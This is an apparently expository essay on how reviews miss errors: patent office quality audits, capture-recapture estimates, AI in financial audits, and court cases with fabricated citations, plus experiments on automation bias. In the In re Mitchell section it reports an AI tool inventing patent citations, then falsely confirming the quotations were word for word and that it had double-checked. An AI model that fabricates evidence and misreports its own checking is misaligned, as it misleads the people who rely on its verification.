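The US patent office checks its examiners' work through its Office of Patent Quality Assurance. Each year, quality reviewers examine about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions, roughly 1% of the total, and judge whether each complies with patent law. Reviewers who find no error call the decision compliant. If they miss an error, it stays in place and also lowers the reported error rate, because the patent office bases the error rates it reports to Congress on these reviews.

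The best account of what happens to such findings is the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program* (August 2025). The audit covers fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and focuses on continuing applications, which build on an applicant's earlier ones.

About 82% of the findings were compliant, and no written policy required a supervisor to recheck any of these compliant findings. The director of the quality office said supervisors should look at some, but the office had no evidence that anyone had done so in those three years. By contrast, a finding that the examiner had broken one of the main legal requirements went to the quality reviewer's supervisor, the examiner's supervisor and a quality specialist in the examiner's department. If the department disputed it, a panel and more senior managers could also look at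 it.

Nobody knows what share of the compliant findings were wrong. If 5% were wrong and all the findings of error were right, the true error rate would be about 22% instead of 18%. If 10% were wrong, it would be about 26%.

The patent office agreed to document how supervisors recheck compliant findings, but it also defended the different treatment. It replied that a compliant finding means the quality reviewer agrees with an experienced examiner, while a finding of error means they disagree. Concentrating on disagreements is a sensible way to save time if the two rarely make the same mistake. But if both overlook the same earlier document, they will agree, and a quality programme that rechecks only disagreements can't detect the error.

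### How lenient checkers escape notice

The quality office had a procedure for auditing quality reviewers who found unusually many or few errors. For each legal requirement, it calculated the average rate at which reviewers found errors and set limits three standard deviations above and below it. The lower limit was below zero, so no reviewer could be selected for finding too few errors. With an average of 11%, the lower limit is negative whenever the standard deviation is more than about 3.7 percentage points.

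The inspector general identified 8 of 62 quality reviewers who found errors at significantly lower rates than their colleagues in at least two of the three years. One found 3 faulty decisions on obviousness in 231; at the average rate of about 11%, the number would have been 25. The quality office had not audited any of the eight reviewers.

A usable limit would have been easy to calculate. If 11% of decisions are faulty and a reviewer sees 231 of them, the standard deviation due to chance is

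√(0.11 × 0.89 / 231) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Three standard deviations below the average is then 4.8%, or about 11 faulty decisions, so a reviewer who found 3 would clearly have qualified for an audit. But quality reviewers specialise in particular technologies, and this one may have worked in a field where examiners make few mistakes. The low rate is a good reason to recheck some of the reviewer's compliant findings, but it doesn't prove they were wrong.

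The patent office replied that the three-standard-deviation rule is a respected method, that it already knew the rule was better at catching high rates than low ones, and that it was testing a new procedure for compliant findings.

GAO found 41 completed quality reviews that managers had reopened and changed between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024. In 39 of them, managers changed the quality reviewer's verdict from error to no error. The formal record contained no explanation for 30 of the 41 changes. The managers may still have been right every time, and 41 reviews are too few to affect the overall error rate much.

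The performance ratings of individual examiners are even less informative, because they treat unchecked work as correct:

error rate = reviewed decisions with a clear error / all decisions the examiner issued

Supervisors must review at least eight decisions per examiner each year, and an average examiner issues about 140. An examiner with a clear error in all eight would have an error rate of 5.7% (8 of 140), low enough to pass. Supervisors don't have to choose the decisions at random, and one examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them pick. In fiscal year 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality.

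### Errors found but not reported or corrected

According to the inspector general, examiners' overall error rate on continuing applications was about 17% in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. This figure did not include double patenting errors. Double patenting means giving an applicant a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it, which can prolong the monopoly. Quality reviewers found these errors in 871 of 10,375 decisions, and including them raises the rate to about 25%. The patent office left them out of its annual performance reports because it considered other problems more important, but it published the rates in separate data.

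Supervisors did not always correct the errors that quality reviewers found. In a random sample of 65 decisions with errors, they had left 23 uncorrected (35%, 90% confidence interval 26% to 45%). In ten of these, the office issued a patent after a quality reviewer had reported that the examiner missed a reason to reject it. The examining departments said that some of the other errors had become irrelevant because applicants had changed or cancelled their claims.

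Corrections seem to have been more common in a separate study of applications with many related patents. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025) reports that after the quality office pointed out missing double patenting rejections, applicants filed terminal disclaimers, which give up the extra patent term, in about 60% of these applications and amended about 30%.

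The inspector general's data end in September 2023 and do not measure any effect of AI. Examiners already had some AI search tools by then, but the audit did not compare decisions made with and without them. The audit does show how a quality programme can fail to count missed errors even when people do the checking.

### Estimating missed errors from two checks

An organisation could instead try to estimate its misses by comparing two checks of the same documents. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

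Suppose one check finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the checks are independent, the second should find the same share of the first check's defects as it finds of all N defects, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. Rearranging gives the two-sample estimate:

N = n₁n₂/m

In the invented example with 100 defects, two tools of the same kind would each find 74 in the raw drafts. Both would find the same 65, made up of 81% of the 80 easy defects and 1% of the 20 hard ones. The estimated total is therefore 74 × 74 / 65, or about 84. Together the tools would find 74 + 74 − 65 = 83, so an auditor would conclude that about one defect remains, when the actual number is 17.

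The auditor can't discover this mistake from the counts. Two tools may find mostly the same defects because few others exist or because both overlook the same ones, and the counts can be identical in both cases. The size of the mistake depends on the covariance from the joint-miss formula. If d₁ and d₂ are the tools' detection rates, the estimate comes out at about

N × d₁d₂ / (d₁d₂ + Cov)

Here d₁d₂ is 0.548 and the covariance is 0.102, which again gives 84. A different second tool would give a very different result, even if it also found 74 of the 100 defects.

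| Second tool | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with the same answers every time | 74 | 74 | 0 | 26 |
| Same kind: 90% of easy, 10% of hard | 65 | 84 | 1 | 17 |
| 74% of easy and 74% of hard | 55 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Opposite strengths: 70% of easy, 90% of hard | 52 | 105 | 9 | 4 |

The estimate in the third row is correct even though the first tool is still much better at finding easy defects than hard ones. The bias disappears if just one tool finds both kinds equally well. If the tools have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high, which might lead to an unnecessary further check but not to false reassurance.

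Both tools also have to check the same uncorrected draft. If the submitter has already corrected the 74 defects, the reviewer's tool can't find any of them, so m is zero and the formula gives no usable estimate. Reviewers rarely receive the draft as it was before the submitter's AI check, so they usually can't make even a biased estimate.

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested the method on simulated software inspections with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The median estimate was 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two-thirds were hard. In the 100-defect example, hard defects make up a little over two-thirds of those left after the submitter's check, so the method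 is especially unsuitable for documents that a tool has already cleaned.

More elaborate formulas allow for differences in how hard defects are to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends one of them, the jackknife estimator, for software inspections. But in El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations with only two inspectors, the jackknife estimate was still 23% too low when a third of the defects were hard to find, and 53% too low when two-thirds were.

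A biased estimate can still be useful for deciding whether to check a document again. Suppose an organisation wants inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, and they find 20 of 30. An estimated total of 24 is 20% too low, but the organisation is right to let the document pass, because 20 is more than 57% of either total. El Emam and Laitenberger concluded that a variant of the two-sample estimate led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. Two similar AI tools would still make a document more likely to pass when it needs another check.

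### How to recheck approved work

Rechecking a random sample of approved documents is a more reliable way to measure missed errors. If 5% of the patent office's compliant findings were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between about 3% and 7%. A sample that size is only about 4% of the compliant findings in a typical year.

Auditors need random selection to measure the overall error rate, although they can often find more errors by checking where they expect them. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the patent office's quality reviewers did extra checks on approved applications with many related filings. They found errors in almost 39% of these checks, but that figure is weak evidence of the error rate among approved applications in general.

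The people who recheck a document should not know the previous verdict, since it would tend to sway them. For a patent, they could receive the application as it first reached the examiner, without the examiner's decision or search results. The sample should also include rejected applications, because otherwise the people rechecking will know that every case passed. Blind examination is expensive. At about 20 hours per application, examining 400 approved applications this way would take 8,000 hours, more than a year's work for four people.

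The recheck also needs a different method from the original review. Instead of running the examiner's AI search again, auditors could search by hand, use a tool built in another way or ask specialists in the field which earlier inventions they know of. Even then they will miss some errors. If they find errors in 5% of approved documents but detect only half of the errors, the real figure is about 10%. Auditors can estimate their detection rate with planted defects, but they will overestimate it if the planted defects are easier to find than real ones.

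Two studies of patents suggest how much the choice of method can matter. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared decisions by the patent offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China on 408,133 inventions. Applicants had sought patents for each invention from at least two of these offices between 2000 and 2006. An office may grant a patent that another refuses because it has a lower standard or because it made a mistake, and the study used a statistical model to separate these causes. By each office's own standard, fewer than 10% of its grants were mistakes.

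The model assumes the offices make mistakes independently. If every office overlooked the same obscure document and granted the patent, the model would count their agreement as evidence of a good invention. The estimate therefore leaves out many errors that similar searches share.

Henkel and Zischka (2015), in *Why most patents are invalid*, were far more pessimistic about patents in Germany. Between 2010 and 2012, the Federal Patent Court declared 45% of the patents it ruled on fully invalid and another 33% partly invalid. Henkel and Zischka analysed these rulings, interviewed 15 practitioners and judges, and surveyed 320 patent attorneys and lawyers. They estimated that a random sample of active patents would do no better in court, with 47% found fully invalid and 82% at least partly invalid.

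The main reason Henkel and Zischka give is prior art that the examiner had not found. A company fighting a patent can spend much more time and money on the search than an examiner can, so it finds documents that another examiner might also miss. That probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates. But their estimate also counts partly invalid patents, and much of their evidence is professional opinion. Courts may also apply stricter standards than patent offices, although Henkel and Zischka considered this a smaller factor.

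### Errors that come to light later

Court rulings and retractions can reveal errors that both the original review and the audit missed. The people who prompt them have different information and a strong reason to look for errors, but they do not choose patents or papers at random.

Only about 0.1% of patents reach trial, according to a 2005 estimate that de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) argues that patent owners' loss rate of around 50% in these disputes is therefore virtually no evidence of the quality of patents in general. The patent office has suggested that companies accused of infringement tend to pay for licences to strong patents and challenge weak ones, which would make patents look worse in court than they are. A 2013 study by Miller, described by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, corrected for some of this selection, but not for which patents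 end up in a dispute, and estimated that 28% of all US patents were invalid.

Policy changes can also alter the number of patents that fail, even if examiners work as before. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US patent office (USPTO), can cancel patents, but the office first decides which challenges go to trial. The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) show that the share of challenges accepted for trial fell from 68% in fiscal year 2024 to 50% in 2025 and 38% in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months, the office refused 407 challenges for reasons within the director's discretion and 102 on the merits or for other reasons.

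Challengers also filed fewer cases, submitting 395 petitions in the same nine months, compared with 1,433 (JD Supra, *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*) in all of fiscal year 2025. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports that the fall followed new policies that discouraged petitions. Someone who tracked only the number of cancelled patents could easily mistake this for better examination. The numbers may soon change again, because the board's judges took back decisions on the merits of challenges from the director on 16 November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*).

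Challenges can also come years after a patent is granted, because a competitor may have no reason to bring one until a product is selling well. A patent that an examiner grants in 2026 with the help of an AI search may not face a serious challenge until the 2030s. By then the office will probably have replaced the tool, so the result will come too late to improve it.

Retraction counts have similar problems. Journals usually retract a paper only after someone reports a fault, so errors in widely read papers are more likely to be found than errors in obscure ones. Some retractions are for misconduct that no referee could have noticed, while many papers with honest mistakes are corrected or left unchanged. Retractions could also rise because AI makes old errors easier to find, even if referees have not become worse. To compare papers from before and after the spread of AI, researchers would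 have to search random samples from both periods with the same methods and allow each group the same number of years for errors to emerge.

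## Financial audits and court filings

Auditors and judges both have a legal duty to do their own checking, whatever tools they use. A lawyer's brief also goes to an opponent who gains by finding mistakes in it, but hardly anyone outside a company has both a reason to recheck its accounts and the documents needed to do so.

### AI on both sides of an audit

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. The company may have used AI to read its sales contracts, classify its payments or estimate how many customers will never pay. The auditor may then use AI to test the results. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports in its *Thematic Review* (2025) that audit firms increasingly use automated tools to assess risks and obtain evidence.

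Auditors can use an AI tool to score every entry in the ledger by how unusual it looks, then examine the oddest ones. This works well for a single strange payment. But if the company's software misclassifies the same kind of sale every month, the wrong entries look normal and get low scores.

Auditors also use AI to read contracts and check whether the company counted its sales as income in the right year. If a customer can return a machine until March, for example, the company may have to wait before it counts the sale. If the company's own AI overlooks such a clause in ten of 1,000 contracts, the auditor needs to find only one of the ten to suspect a wider problem and look further.

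| Auditor's check | Chance of finding at least one of the ten |
|---|---|
| A person reads 60 contracts chosen at random | 46% |
| A tool reads all 1,000 and repeats every mistake of the company's tool | 0% |
| A tool reads all 1,000 and has a 10% chance of catching each mistake | 65% |
| A tool reads all 1,000 and has a 50% chance of catching each mistake | 99.9% |

These invented figures assume that a person notices the clause in any contract they open, and that the auditor follows up a single correct flag. Under those assumptions, even a poor tool can beat a traditional sample because it reads every contract. The exception is a tool that makes exactly the same mistakes as the company's, and an auditor who gets a clean result can't tell whether their tool does.

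International and US auditing standards treat evidence from an independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone, because managers prepare the accounts and may gain from making them look good. Reading the company's documents with a different AI tool doesn't make them an independent source. If a sales manager keeps a side agreement out of the contract folder, no tool that reads the folder will find it, whoever built it. But a customer who confirms the terms in writing can reveal the agreement, even if the auditor reads the reply with the same model that the company used.

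For estimates, the international standard lets auditors look at what happened after the end of the financial year, test how managers arrived at the figure, or make their own estimate. Suppose managers expect customers to leave £8 million unpaid, and the auditor's model, using the company's payment records, estimates £8.2 million. The two figures are close, but if staff have been reissuing overdue invoices with new dates, both are too low. Bank statements from the following months could expose the problem because the money would still not have arrived.

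### What regulators have found

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its first guidance on AI, along with its review of how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools before auditors use them. According to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), the main concern was that Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars had built AI into their audits but were not tracking how it affected audit quality.

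The FRC (2025) nevertheless said that AI has significant potential to improve audits if firms use it responsibly. That may be true, but firms can't tell unless they measure AI's effect on their audits. Testing a tool before approval can show whether it reads contracts accurately, but not whether auditors will open fewer contracts once they have it, or whether it will still find many problems after a company has cleaned its records with a similar tool.

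Counting the errors that auditors report would not be enough either, since a fall could mean better accounts or more missed errors. To tell which, audit firms would have to pay other people to repeat part of the work, and the results might embarrass the firms.

Audit firms have to keep records of the AI tools they use. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) calls for documentation in each audit file, although firms can hold some details of a tool's development and operation centrally. An inspector can use these records to see what the auditor relied on, but would have to check the contracts the tool reviewed to find out what it missed.

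The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, a summary by the accountancy body ACCA, says that how much extra checking is needed depends on the tool and its use. The FRC's examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test income. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* adds that final responsibility always stays with the human auditor. That makes clear who is to blame for a missed error, but an auditor who accepts responsibility for a summary of board minutes may still have no reason to suspect that it leaves out a lawsuit.

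There is also little US evidence on the tools' effect. In July 2024 the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, reported on conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. The audit firms were using it mainly for administration and research. The report did not measure how many errors they missed, and it is now dated because practice is changing fast. The board also adopted rules in 2024 that require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them. A bank statement, for example, is weaker evidence if it went through the company's systems first.

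### Auditors who trust AI too little

Auditors can also miss errors by ignoring a tool. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors the same evidence contradicting managers' estimate of a complex figure. They told some auditors that it came from the audit firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those told it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the managers' figure, especially when managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs.

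When auditors distrust an AI tool, the company benefits, because its figure stands unless they challenge it. If managers value an asset at £50 million and the evidence supports £44 million, an auditor who asks for a reduction of only £2 million leaves the asset overvalued by £4 million. If the audit firm has replaced its human specialist with an AI system, an auditor who discounts the AI may catch less than they did with the specialist.

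The experiment predates the widespread use of generative AI, and auditors who now use such tools daily may react differently. It also didn't test how auditors react when managers say their own estimate came from an AI. Auditors might distrust both estimates, or they might take agreement between the two as confirmation.

### In re Mitchell

Court cases show in more detail how individual errors got through. Brian Mitchell, a lawyer who ran a small firm in San Francisco, represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a patent lawsuit against Mission First Tactical. The two companies disagreed about the meaning of ten terms, such as "guide rails", in two patents on ammunition magazines. Before a court can decide whether a product infringes a patent, it has to settle what such terms mean, a step called claim construction.

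Each side proposed definitions in a joint chart and supported them with passages from the patents and from their prosecution history, the record of exchanges between the applicant and the patent office. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that Magpul's side cited the patents' descriptions 22 times and the prosecution history 26 times. AI had invented all of these citations except two to the descriptions.

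Mitchell described the process to the judge at a hearing in April 2025:

1. Mitchell uploaded the patent records to an AI tool and asked it to find supporting citations.
2. Mitchell asked the same tool to confirm that the quotations were word for word. It confirmed them.
3. Mitchell asked it to double-check its work, and it reported that it had.
4. Mitchell gave the results to a different AI, which didn't catch the errors. "Rather, it compounded the problem," Mitchell said.

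The citations therefore passed two checks by the tool that produced them and one by another tool. The first two failures look like a tool accepting its own errors, though one case can't show whether it would have been stricter with another model's citations.

The third failure is harder to explain. In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), Mitchell stated that the second AI's task was to cross-check the citations. Neither this statement nor the account at the hearing makes clear whether the second tool also had the patent records. Without them, it could check only whether the citations looked plausible. If it had them, it failed at a comparison that an ordinary word search can do.

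Mitchell could have caught the errors by opening the patents. Citations to a patent give column and line numbers. For example, one entry in Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart* cites column 4, lines 39–44, for a passage about guide rails, and a reader can check whether it is there without legal or technical knowledge. At two minutes each, checking all 48 citations would have taken a little over an hour and a half. Searching the files for a few words from each quotation would have been faster, but a search can fail on scanned pages, so Mitchell would have had to look up some passages by hand.

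Software that checks legal citations would probably not have helped, because it compares them with a database of court decisions, and Mitchell cited the records of particular patents. Mission First's lawyer, Jason Jackson, told the court that the case was worse than earlier ones because the AI had made up evidence, not just legal authorities.

Accounts differ on how much the first tool wrote. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes one tool drafting the proposed claim constructions and a second reviewing them. Mitchell said in the status report that AI helped assemble the citations, and that the definitions were based on the real patents and prosecution history. If so, the definitions may have been reasonable even though nearly all the evidence cited for them was false.

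Lawyers for the opposing party, Mission First, exposed the problem when they reported errors under two of the ten terms. Mitchell then checked the whole chart and found that the problem was much wider. The errors were discovered before the judge had relied on the chart, and Magpul asked the court for permission to replace it. Mitchell also admitted taking on more work than one person could manage, which may explain the decision to use a second AI instead of doing 48 lookups.

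Mitchell lost the lead role in the case, and Mission First estimated the cost of sorting out the mistakes at around $10,000. The US patent office publicly reprimanded Mitchell in an order posted in August 2026. Nikolaidis (2026) reports in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* that this was the office's first disciplinary order involving the use of AI.

*Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) describes a California lawyer who, like Mitchell, relied on a second tool. The lawyer cross-checked a brief with AI tools and still filed 21 fabricated citations. Mixon warns lawyers who work alone not to assume that AI tools verify each other's work. Such cases are a poor guide to how often a second tool fails, because when the tool catches an invented citation, the lawyer deletes it and no court hears about it.

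### An order that cited cases that did not exist

The false citations in Mitchell's case never made it into a ruling, but two in a Georgia divorce case did. A husband had obtained a divorce in July 2022 after announcing the proceedings in a publication instead of delivering the papers to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

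In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals traces how this probably happened. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in response to the wife's request, and she also appeared to have written the order. Courts often ask the winning side to draft an order for the judge to sign, which saves time but means that the judge is reviewing a submission. If the judge signs without looking up the cases, the lawyer's error becomes part of the court's order.

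The wife pointed out the false cases when she asked for permission to appeal. Lynch ignored the point and responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were to invented cases or irrelevant real ones. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal. The appeals court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

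The appeals court suspected from the pattern of false citations that Lynch had used generative AI, but wrote that it could only speculate. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and there is no evidence that the trial judge used AI. *Shahid v. Esaam* therefore involves suspected AI use by the submitter and a missed check by the reviewer, but it doesn't show that a review tool made the judge careless.

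A legal rule also nearly kept the error from being corrected. The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. The presumption was overcome because the false cases appeared in the order itself. It might have been harder to overcome if the error had been subtler, such as a misreading of a real case.

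### Rulings that court staff drafted with AI

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced by AI. Both judges admitted that their staff had used AI, so these are confirmed cases of AI use by the reviewer.

Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors in his order that a federal appeals court later described. The order named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited statements by four people who did not appear in the record and may not exist.

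Wingate (2025), in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Wingate's staff normally review a draft several times, partly with a citation checker that also uses AI and whose results the clerks verify. In this case, they published an early draft by mistake. If nobody ran the citation checker on that draft, it can't have misled anyone. Wingate also wrote that he could not say whether the parties used AI in their filings.

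The other ruling, by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, concerned an investor lawsuit against a drug company. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, it contained false quotations attributed to the defendants and to earlier decisions, and it listed certain cases as ones courts had refused to dismiss when they had dismissed them. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that this ruling had also skipped the usual review.

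These two rulings are weak evidence of automation bias among judges, because it doesn't appear that anyone read the drafts, found them convincing and let the errors through. The rulings do show that a review can add defects that weren't in the submissions, as GPT-5.5 did when it broke working programs while reviewing them. Because the drafts looked finished, staff may have become less strict about what they published, but the judges' explanations don't establish that.

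The first correction in Mississippi did not remove all the errors. Two days after the order appeared, state lawyers asked the court to correct it, and Wingate replaced it the next day. Robinson reports that the new version still cited an appeals case that does not exist. The Senate committee's summary of the state's request mentions wrong parties, misquotations, unsupported facts and unknown individuals, but no invented case. Wingate's staff may have fixed the listed errors without checking the rest of the order, much as a reviewer might with errors flagged by a tool.

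The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. In October 2026, the appeals court confirmed that the case didn't exist, cancelled a later order blocking the law and assigned the lawsuit to another judge. It also found what it described as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions, which checking that the cases existed would not have revealed.

Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeals court could read it only because the state had attached a copy to another document. Deleting a faulty ruling prevents people from relying on it, but also makes the court's errors harder to count.

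Both judges then changed their rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second independent review, with printed copies of every cited case, and that Neals has banned the use of AI in drafting rulings. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows staff to use and experiment with AI.

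### What an opposing party adds

None of these cases has established AI use by both the submitter and the reviewer.

| Case | AI use by the submitter | AI use by the court | Who first reported the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In re Mitchell | Established | No evidence | Opposing lawyers |
| Shahid v. Esaam | Suspected | No evidence | The wife, after the order |
| Wingate's order | Not known | Established | The state's lawyers |
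| Neals's ruling | Not known | Established | The defendants' lawyers |

In all four cases, the losing or opposing side reported the errors. Opponents have a reason to look, and they often have information that neither a drafting tool nor a judge's clerk has. Mississippi's lawyers knew who had sued the state, and the drug company's lawyers could tell which quotations their clients had never produced. Because opponents draw on different information, they may not miss the same errors as the tools.

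Courts sometimes find invented citations themselves, as in a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. But checking an opponent's filing takes time that someone has to pay for, and a litigant who can't afford a lawyer may never do it. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

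Opponents also have little reason to report errors that help them or don't affect the result, and they can be late to report others. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's response cited false cases before the judge ruled, but the earliest challenge that Watkins describes came in the request to appeal. A judge who expects the other side to check every citation may check fewer, and errors can then get through if the other side doesn't check them.

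Opposing lawyers' checks on each other's filings could also become less independent as more lawyers use AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue. Two lawyers with similar tools might overlook the same weak argument, but either should still be able to expose an invented case by looking it up in a database.

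An audit has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer. The company pays the auditor, and investors, who want accurate accounts, can't see the contracts or bank records behind them. Regulators inspect only some audits. Whistleblowers and investors who bet against a company's shares may uncover serious errors, but usually after the accounts are published. In the invented example, where 17 errors in 100 pass both sides' tools, an opponent who finds three-quarters of them would leave about four, whereas in an audit any that the auditor overlooks are likely to stay.

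This difference also affects how many AI errors become public. Court filings are mostly public, and someone has a reason to read them closely. If an AI tool misreads a contract during an audit, people outside the company and its audit firm may never find out. The known cases of invented citations in court are therefore not evidence that lawyers and judges use AI more carelessly than companies and auditors do.

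Many of the figures in accounts are also harder to check than citations. A reviewer can look up whether a cited court case exists, but several estimates of unpaid debts may be reasonable, and an outsider with all the documents might still be unable to prove one wrong.

Like authors answering a referee, managers mostly contest audit findings that hurt them. They will produce a contract that disproves a tool's false alarm, but they have little reason to point out an error that makes profits look higher.

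## Changes to the review process that help find errors

Reviewers have to catch errors themselves when nobody outside the review has both a reason to look for missed errors and the information to find them. Editors, patent offices and audit firms can change at what point reviewers see a tool's output, what reviewers are accountable for and what the tools check. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on short tasks, but very few have measured whether the changes help reviewers find more defects in real documents.

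### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the tool's verdict, because the verdict can anchor their judgement. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think it through.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from overlooking the main source of carbohydrate, much as a review tool might overlook a defect. Some workers saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

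| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing steps, workers regained just under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that workers also rejected a little more of the good advice. The three steps did not differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than waiting. The steps also seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, so they may help tired referees less.

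In a newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of answering first, without combining it with other changes. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In those scenarios, trainees who answered before seeing the recommendation ended up with the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. The trainees who answered first did about as well as a group with no AI.

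When the recommendation was good, the two groups did almost equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%. But the confidence interval is wide, and answering first could have lowered the odds of a right answer by up to 40%. A tool that misleads people half the time is also unusually bad, so any protection against it looks more valuable than it would with a better tool.

The order of the human and AI opinions mattered less with a better tool. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so being drawn towards its answers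 mostly helped.

The benefit of judging first therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong about things that matter. If the submitter has already used a similar tool to correct the document, the benefit should be larger than it was for these doctors.

The order in which the doctor and the AI answer can also bias the AI. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis anyway. A referee who wants a second check should therefore give the tool the paper without their own notes.

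Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

None of these experiments involved reading a long document. When reviewing a paper, judging first means reading the whole paper before opening the tool, which removes much of the time savings. A journal could withhold the tool's output until the referee files a list of problems, but a referee in a hurry could file a short, vague list. Referees who know that a tool will check the paper afterwards might also read it less closely.

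### Warning reviewers that the tool makes mistakes

A warning costs almost nothing, and many AI products already display one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The AI was right about 50 of 60 samples and wrong about all ten of one type, in which the split was 60 to 40. These are the error rates on that type:

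| Experiment | Warning | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 29% | – |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, warnings seemed to work. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, although the results for the two versions of that message did not differ significantly. The third experiment repeated the general warning with new participants and added a group without AI. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and both groups with AI did far worse than the group without it.

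People also followed the AI when they knew it made mistakes. In the first experiment, the unwarned participants estimated its error rate at 22%, above the true 17%, but they still made many more errors on samples where it was wrong than on other samples. People can learn from a general warning how much to distrust a tool, but not where to look for its mistakes.

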